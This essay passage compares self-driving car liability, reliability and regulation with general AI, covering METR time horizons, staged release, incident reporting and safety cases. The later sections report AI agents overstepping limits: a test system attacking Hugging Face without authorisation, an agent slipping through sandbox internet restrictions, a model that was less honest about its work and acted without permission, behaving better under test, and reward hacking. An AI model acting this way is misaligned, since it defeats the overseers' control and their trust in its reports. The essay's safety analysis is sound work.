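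The victim's own share of the blame also affects the award, and the rules vary by state. Suppose a pedestrian with losses of $1 million is 20% responsible for a crash. Most states would reduce the award to $800,000, but a few would award nothing to a pedestrian who was even partly at fault. If the pedestrian is 50% responsible, some states award $500,000 and others nothing. The outcome can depend on the driverless car's video and sensor records, which the company holds.

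According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the truck bill would give the manufacturer the duties of a human driver but wouldn't create or limit anyone's liability, so juries would still decide who pays.

Britain has a simpler arrangement for victims. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Shenzhen's 2022 rules are similar. If a driverless car is at fault, its owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect. In both places, the injured person doesn't have to work out which component failed before being paid.

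Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. If a car has no one in it, there is no operator to charge. In the Cruise case, the federal criminal charge was for the false report, not the injury. Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence for a company to give false or incomplete safety information when it seeks authorisation, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. Senior managers can also be prosecuted. But a company that told regulators everything and still deployed a dangerous car would not have committed that offence.

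## What does the slow arrival of driverless cars say about other AI?

Driverless cars took about six years to get from an almost perfect demonstration ride to a small public service, and about ten to reach a large one. People who expect AI to spread slowly through other work often point to that delay. Their argument is strong where a rare mistake does serious, irreversible harm, but much weaker where someone checks the work before a mistake can cause any.

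### Forty years of demonstrations

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, traces the first demonstrations to a truck that Carnegie Mellon University had driving itself on roads in 1986. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, about a ride he took around Palo Alto in 2014 in one of the Google cars that later became Waymo's. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the work people do.)

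Many companies thought so too.

| Year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It didn't |
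| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began robotaxi rides in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Waymo's 2020 service covered only part of the Phoenix area. The company widened its service in 2024, when it dropped its waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

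The table makes forecasters look worse than they were, because it contains only promises that failed. But companies had a reason to name early dates, since doing so helped them raise money and hire engineers. Karpathy thinks fundraising also explains much of the over-optimism about AI today.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow part of the work a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and one that works 99% of the time has its second. He says "every single nine is the same amount of work".

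A car that completes 90% of its trips without failing will fail on 1,000 trips out of 10,000. At 99% it fails on 100, and at 99.9% on ten. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 900 failures, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes just as much work and prevents nine. Karpathy says he is now "very unimpressed by demos". Even a car that fails on one trip in ten will give most visitors a perfect ride, so a demonstration can't show how far along the engineers are.

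He estimates that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. This is an engineer's impression, and he doesn't say whether he is counting failures per trip, per mile or something else. Later nines could take more work than earlier ones if the remaining failures come from many different rare situations.

The march of nines is exponential improvement, even though it sounds slow. If each nine takes *c* years, the failure rate after *t* years is proportional to 10^(−*t*/*c*). Driving takes so long because it needs so many nines. Waymo's rate of one injury crash per 1.5 million miles is a little over six nines of reliability per mile.

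### From half the time to nearly always

The best-known measure of progress in general AI starts at a much lower success rate, 50%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tests AI agents on tasks that are mostly in software. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and agents usually finish several times faster.

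By May 2026 the leading model could complete tasks that take people about 16 hours, with a 50% success rate, and this alarmed people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that measuring success at 50% shows nothing about whether a model performs reliably.

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each further stretch of length *T*, where *T* is its 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The longest task on which it succeeds with probability *p* is

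*t* = *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

With *T* at 16 hours and *p* at 99.9%, the job length is 16 × 0.00144 hours, or about 1.4 minutes. So a system that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person two working days would be dependable, by this standard, only on jobs that take a person less than a minute and a half. Each additional nine in *p* divides that length by ten.

METR also measures an 80% horizon, which can be used to check the model. The 80% figures below for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

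| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | About 5 hours | About 4 hours |

The prediction is too high every time. The individual measurements are rough, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. But Gus Hamilton found the same pattern in every model he examined, and in February 2026 Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption was probably wrong. Agents' risk of failure is highest early in a task and falls as they go on.

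One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent that is still on course after an hour is probably working on a task it can do.

Hamilton's version raises the ratio of logarithms in the formula to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents. This shortens the 99.9% horizon from 1.4 minutes to about one second. That figure is unreliable, because a different curve fits METR's data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

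METR can't settle the question with its current tests. It runs each model about 1,000 times in all, and even 1,000 independent successes would only rule out failure rates above 0.3%. A few faulty tasks would also make the result unreliable, since an agent can't score 99% on a test if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

### Waymo on the same scale

If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, they drive about 75,000 hours per injury crash. A car would then have a 99.98% chance of driving 16 hours without an injury crash, while the agent completes its 16-hour task half the time.

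The comparison favours the car because it sets injury crashes against failed programming tasks, which are much less serious. If METR scored driving as strictly as it scores software, illegally passing a school bus or stalling in a junction would count as a failure even when nobody was hurt. On the earlier rough estimates, Waymo's cars illegally passed between one in 250 and one in 2,000 stopped school buses in autumn 2025, which is only two or three nines of reliability. On the other hand, Waymo's crash count includes crashes that other drivers caused. A system can have six nines for one kind of failure and two for another, so a claim that an AI is "99.9% reliable" means little without a definition of failure.

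### Mistakes that somebody can catch

Most office work doesn't need 99.9% reliability. According to Ord's reading of the data, the skilled people METR hired succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. They lacked the background knowledge that an employee builds up, but employees' work is imperfect too, and companies can run on it because colleagues review it and fix the errors.

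Being able to retry also helps. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time. A programmer with a good test can discard the bad versions, but a car that hits a child can't try again. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself lists the rarity of penalties for mistakes among the differences between its tasks and real ones.

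But retries work only if the attempts fail independently. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, ten attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 67%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

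Karpathy disagrees that software is generally forgiving. A mistake in code that a company relies on could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he calls the possible harm "almost unbounded". The volume of work adds to the risk. If an agent makes one catastrophic mistake in every seven years of human work, or about 14,000 working hours, then 10,000 copies working five times as fast as a person would together make one about every 17 minutes.

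Karpathy makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let a model write programs for casual use without checking the code closely. That may explain why he was cautious about agents in October 2025 but enthusiastic the following June, when Willison quoted his praise for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Many of the things Karpathy recommended asking it for, such as dashboards and single-use apps, are easy to throw away if they turn out wrong.

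### No fleet and no permit

Waymo had to buy cars, equip depots and satisfy regulators before it could expand. Patel points out that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agrees and says "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

This shortens the delay after a system works, but not the time it takes to add each nine of reliability. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in 2020 and is still adding cities six years later, whereas a software company can send an update to all its customers in a day. Some software also needs permission, for example to diagnose patients, and customers may hesitate until they know who pays for errors. Karpathy expects other AI to meet resistance like that of the San Francisco protesters who put traffic cones on driverless cars to stop them.

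He also warns that an empty driver's seat can mislead, because the remote staff are out of sight. "We haven't actually removed the person," he says. He admits he doesn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, and Waymo's remote workers answer questions without driving. But the warning applies to any AI service that looks automatic but has hidden workers correcting it.

### How fast are the nines coming?

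General models may also gain reliability faster than driving systems did. Patel suggests that engineers spent much of the last decade giving cars basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. If so, bringing AI into a new kind of work would be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy isn't convinced and says the models still have many gaps.

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months. Under the constant-risk model, adding another nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings. That is roughly 23 months at the slower pace, about what Karpathy remembers from Tesla, and 13 months at the faster one.

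Benchmarks may overstate progress on real work, however. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and agents did worse on messier ones. A November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks requiring judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

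OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from the same month, estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded without help on 46% of actual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If the mistakes that make a task fail occur at random, a 23% success rate corresponds to an average of 1.47 such mistakes per task, and a 46% rate to 0.78. The average thus fell by nearly half in seven months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction would take about 25 months, which is again close to Karpathy's figure for Tesla.

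| Success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks | Average mistakes per task | Date at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.78 | October 2026 (OpenAI's estimate) |
| 80% | 0.22 | End of 2027 |
| 99% | 0.01 | Autumn 2030 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | End of 2032 |

These dates extrapolate seven months of a company's own estimates over six years, so they could easily be wrong by years. Progress might speed up as AI does more of the research, or stall because some of the tasks are ambiguous or impossible.

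### Which forecasts does the driving record support?

The history of driverless cars supports forecasts that put several years between a convincing demonstration and a dependable service when a system has to work unsupervised and its mistakes are serious. It is also a reason to doubt launch dates from companies that are raising money. But it is a single case, and other jobs need more or less reliability, so we can't use it to set a standard delay for every kind of AI.

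The slow arrival of driverless cars counts against assuming that people can safely hand AI agents jobs as long as the tasks they complete on benchmarks. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for flawed tasks. The benchmark trend would suggest tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also notes that AI 2027, a well-known forecast scenario published in 2025, had agents completing software tasks several months long by now.

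The slow arrival of driverless cars is poor evidence that other AI will have little effect until it is reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which was used largely to assist human researchers who remained in control. An assistant can save a researcher a lot of time even if it is wrong one time in five, whereas a car that crashed on one trip in five would be useless.

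The automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 is therefore less like a driverless car than it sounds. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that would work under human supervision. The extrapolation above reaches 80% success on two-to-four-hour tasks a few months before March 2028, so the delays in driving are weak evidence against the target. They are much stronger evidence against letting such a system work unchecked in 2028, when the same extrapolation predicts that it would still fail more than one task in ten.

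Driverless cars did eventually arrive, so people who concluded from the missed dates that they would never work were also wrong. Brin predicted five years, but a small service in Phoenix took eight and wider service in San Francisco and Los Angeles took twelve. Karpathy's description of the deployments as "pretty minimal" in October 2025 was soon out of date. A year later, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week.

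## Do safety methods from the road work for general AI systems?

Safety methods from the road can reduce the everyday failures of general AI systems, which people can ask to do almost any task. But these methods can't show that a highly capable system won't cause a catastrophe, because they depend on features of driving that may not apply to such a system.

In 2023, soon after her time as a safety adviser at NHTSA, Missy Cummings made an early attempt to apply lessons from self-driving cars to the rest of AI. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots work on the same principles, because both guess what comes next from patterns in their training data. In *Deploying AI*, the slides for a later talk, she offers the essay's five lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

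| Lesson | An example from the essay | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors in coding replace human errors in driving | A Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021 | A Waymo update made cars drive past stopped school buses |
| Failures are hard to predict | Cars braked hard for no obvious reason | Waymo cars detected flood water and drove into it |
| Probabilities are no substitute for judgement | A Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly expected an oncoming car to turn | A Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic |
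| Maintaining AI is as important as creating it | A Cruise car hit an articulated bus after guessing its length from ordinary buses | Waymo's first correction for closed freeway lanes didn't hold |
| AI affects whole systems | About 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic | Hundreds of Waymos stalled in a power cut |

The lessons still describe well how the cars fail. Waymo has recalled cars for driving into chains, gates and telephone poles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026). But Cummings also used the first lesson to dispute the claim that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. Waymo's record on city streets contradicts her, since its cars crash less than people do despite their software errors.

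Cummings's statement that self-driving cars have about twice as many rear-end collisions is also out of date. Even on a pessimistic reading of Waymo's injury data, other drivers hit its cars from behind only about 1.4 times as often as they hit each other, and Waymo's cars seldom hit anyone from behind. Her evidence of sudden braking included 758 complaints about Teslas, which had drivers supervising them, so it is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

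Maintenance also carries a risk, because an update can make a system worse, as happened with Waymo's school bus fault. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release, which had been planned for autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

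Cummings contrasted language models, which might only talk nonsense, with self-driving cars, which could kill someone. That was a fair contrast when chatbots only produced text, but companies now give models access to computers and let them act. In July 2026 an OpenAI system under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Nobody had authorised the attack. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test, so the incident is a warning about what such systems can do but doesn't show how its public products behave.

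A person can distrust advanced AI and still trust driverless cars. In *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, calls Waymo's cars "vastly safer than human drivers" and says we know this for certain. That certainty is justified for injuries but premature for deaths. Yet he thinks even the more careful AI companies take badly inadequate precautions. His two positions are consistent if the methods that work for a car fail for a more general system.

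### A stated domain of use

The maker of a driverless car can list the roads, speeds and weather conditions in which it may drive, and outsiders can often see whether the car stays within those limits. When California barred Waymo from freeways, the rule was easy to state, and Waymo could obey it by routing its cars along other streets.

Nobody can write such a list for a general model, because customers buy it partly for tasks its maker hasn't thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that designers of systems for open-ended settings may have only a partial description of the environment, or none. Forbidding certain subjects doesn't solve the problem, because the same request to find weak points in a company's network could come from its security staff or from a criminal.

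Limiting what the model can reach is easier. A bookkeeping agent could have permission to read one company's invoices but no way to send money. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now believes in training its most capable models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes (closed computing environments) and cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

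But an agent may test its limits in a way that a car doesn't, because a gap in its sandbox might help it finish a task. A gap in the boundary of its service area wouldn't help a Waymo. To look for gaps in the sandbox, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, that is good evidence that the sandbox will contain models of similar ability, but the next model may be better at finding gaps.

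Rules about when to stop may transfer more easily. An opinion article, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), argues that makers should specify when a robotaxi may act alone, when it must slow or stop, and who can override it, and that regulators should know what a remote helper may authorise and how the company logs it. An AI agent could follow similar rules, and stopping is usually less risky for an agent than for a car. A car that stops to ask for help may block an ambulance, but an agent that waits for approval before deleting a database usually only delays its owner.

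### Staged release

Waymo opened its service in one city after another, and the number of people at risk grew roughly in step with its fleet. Even the expansion it plans by the end of 2027 would only multiply that fleet by five. OpenAI describes three stages for its models: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

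Software can expand much more abruptly than a fleet of cars. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 tasks causes a serious incident. By RAND's reasoning, the company could be 95% confident that serious incidents occur in no more than one in 200,000 tasks. If 100 million customers then each give the model one task a day, there could still be up to 500 serious incidents every day. The company could let customers in gradually, but it would have to hold back while its competitors expanded.

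Staging also works only if the early stages are harmless. A test car in a locked garage endangers nobody, but the Hugging Face attack came from a test. OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this behaviour and set thresholds at which it blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Track tests of a car can be unrepresentative too, but testers don't have to ask whether the car is driving well because it has detected the test.

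The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that stages can still work, since OpenAI found the faults before customers had the model. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can also withdraw it faster than Waymo can collect its cars. But it can't get back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

### Incident reports

Companies find it hard to hide a crash on a public road because it causes damage, and often an injured person, a police officer or an insurer knows about it. But an attempted break-in by an AI agent may leave no sign that anyone outside the company would notice, and the agent may give a false account of what it did.

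California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for meeting both laws, covering risks such as cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its risk assessments apply to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. How broadly companies and regulators read "in some cases" matters because an agent can do harm before anyone releases it.

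Companies also need a clear rule for when to report an incident. For driverless cars, the trigger is mainly physical contact, though even that produced years of reports about scrapes. Mowshowitz wants companies to treat an AI agent's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the agent gives up. That would provide more warnings before serious harm, but someone would have to interpret the agent's behaviour. An agent that requests a forbidden web page may be trying to escape, or it may have followed a bad link.

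The main flaw in the federal crash reports is that they leave out mileage, and AI regulators could avoid repeating it. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Ten escape attempts by AI agents would be alarming in 1,000 runs and much less so in ten million. AI companies should therefore have to report incidents along with how many tasks their agents carried out and what access the agents had.

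Regulators need a way to act on the reports too. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a newsletter by decadeseven, proposes treating an agent that exceeds its instructions like a car with an unpredictable accelerator. Investigators would look for the defect, and the maker would have to repair it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Tesla vice-president Lars Moravy said his company would accept responsibility for incidents caused by a "software error", according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. A similar commitment from AI companies would give them more reason to find errors early.

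Recalling software is technically easy, but Waymo's repeated recalls show how hard it is to know whether a fix has worked. OpenAI has had the same trouble. It rebuilt its containment after the Hugging Face attack, but in September another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot.

### Safety cases for AI models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a safety case covers deployment "in a given context". This condition is hard for a general model to meet, because customers will use it in contexts its maker never described. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to justify building a system as well as deploying it.

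Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't try |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

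The easiest safety claim to test is that a system is unable to do something dangerous, because testers can try hard to make it do so. A golf cart is safe for much the same reason, since it can't do much harm. This argument weakens as systems become more capable, and the developer then has to rely on safeguards or on the system's good behaviour. For driverless cars, a crash record can eventually support a claim of good behaviour. For general AI systems, a record without catastrophes gives much weaker support, because catastrophes are expected to be rare anyway.

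On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of the most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be safety cases, which it calls "an aspirational north star". The proposal doesn't cover how employees or customers later use the model.

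*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the rules. The safety case must explain how OpenAI will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if staff later discover something that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

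During training, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time pauses the run automatically. This is a sensible safeguard against human lapses, because it works even if the person on duty is asleep. But the delay has to be short. OpenAI designed its monitoring to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and an agent that works five times as fast as a person could do two and a half hours of human work in that time.

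The required dissent should help offset the authors' bias towards their own case. Waymo's critics would probably welcome the same rule. But under OpenAI's proposal, only OpenAI employees have a veto. Internal overseers and auditors can inspect the documents, but no outside body can stop a run. California's DMV, by contrast, can reject Waymo's evidence and keep the company's cars off the freeways.

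By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Most of an old safety case still applies to a new version of Waymo's software, which usually does the same job on the same streets, but a new general AI model may be able to do things that the old safety case didn't need to consider.

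Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement, but he doesn't think completing everything on it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the list relies on enumerating risks. Koopman and Widen raised a similar objection to standards for driverless cars. The objection is stronger for general AI because the system may be better than its makers at finding a risk they left out.

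In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, argues that AI companies need to look beyond rules to their culture. Uber had operators, cameras and procedures before the death in Tempe, but nobody made sure they worked. Dissent at an AI company would be equally useless if everyone expected the leadership to ignore it.

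### How a general agent differs from a car

A car can steer, brake and accelerate, and physics limits where those actions can take it. At 25 miles an hour, it can't be much more than 12 metres away a second later, so a formula for a safe following distance can cover every possible manoeuvre of the car in front. An AI agent that can write and run programs could contact a computer on another continent in the same second, and there is no comparable formula for keeping its programs from harming a bank, for example. Restricting the agent's access limits what it can do, as physics limits a car, but also makes it less useful.

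Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, but nobody has counted how often employees exceed their authority per thousand tasks, so it is hard to say whether an AI agent does so more or less often. Employers could measure this for particular jobs, such as customer service. For work beyond human ability, there would be no human record for comparison. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a system that fully shares its makers' intentions could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand.

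AI agents already have many small accidents, such as misreporting their work and using tools without permission, so a lack of them is a less convincing difference from cars. The difficulty is knowing what these small failures imply about large ones. A fleet's minor and serious crashes often share causes, such as late braking, so fewer minor crashes suggest fewer serious ones. But if an agent behaves well in small matters because it recognises that someone is checking, its record could improve while the larger danger stays the same. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

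The biggest difference between self-driving cars and general AI systems is the worst case. If each of Waymo's 4,488 driverless cars had a crash that killed one person on the same day, the death toll would equal about 41 days of ordinary American road deaths. That would be a terrible disaster, but anyone can estimate its limit. The harm from an AI agent that attacked power networks or helped someone make a biological weapon has no such obvious limit.

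The usual statistics also work poorly for harms that are rare and enormous. Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99.9% chance that no disaster happens in the first ten years. If a robotaxi fleet killed 1,000 people a year, the problem would be clear within a week.

An agent may also pursue something its operators didn't intend. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, which can include cheating, known as reward hacking. Waymo's cars also had wrong priorities when they drove around school buses to clear the road, but they didn't look for ways around the people trying to correct them. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's people set the task, and the system pursued it in a way they hadn't authorised. This doesn't require malice, and a more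 capable system could do the same with more serious results.

### What outside measurement and limits can achieve

The best reply to these differences is that outsiders have measured and restricted self-driving cars without understanding their neural networks. The IIHS researchers counted crashes without seeing Waymo's code. Cameras on Austin's school buses showed that Waymo's cars were still passing the buses after the company considered its correction sufficient. California then ended driverless freeway trips in the state by withdrawing permission. Streetsblog USA likewise says that, for future standards, regulators need evidence of how a car behaves in exceptional situations but don't need every line of its software.

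Cummings reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 essay, whose policy recommendations have held up better than its crash figures. She opposed a ban or pause on AI but wanted agencies to define operating boundaries, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology, because companies "should not be left to police themselves".

General AI still lacks an agreed measure that outsiders can check. Altman and Brockman now propose common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. As a basis for the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

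(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. This is a measure of ability, so using it to judge safety would be like judging a car's safety by its engine power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't verify.

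In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to the companies that develop it and the societies that govern it. Self-driving cars give his argument some support, since Uber could have left Volvo's emergency brakes on and Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging. Mowshowitz agrees that careful operation solves most problems with today's systems. He doubts it would be enough for much more capable ones, and crash records can't settle that disagreement.

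Enforcement on the road also tends to come after the first failures. California acted after Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones, and it could wait that long because nobody had died there. For harms that a society could not recover from, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company to check the evidence before training or release. OpenAI's proposal for capability limits does not specify how anyone would enforce them or what part governments would play.
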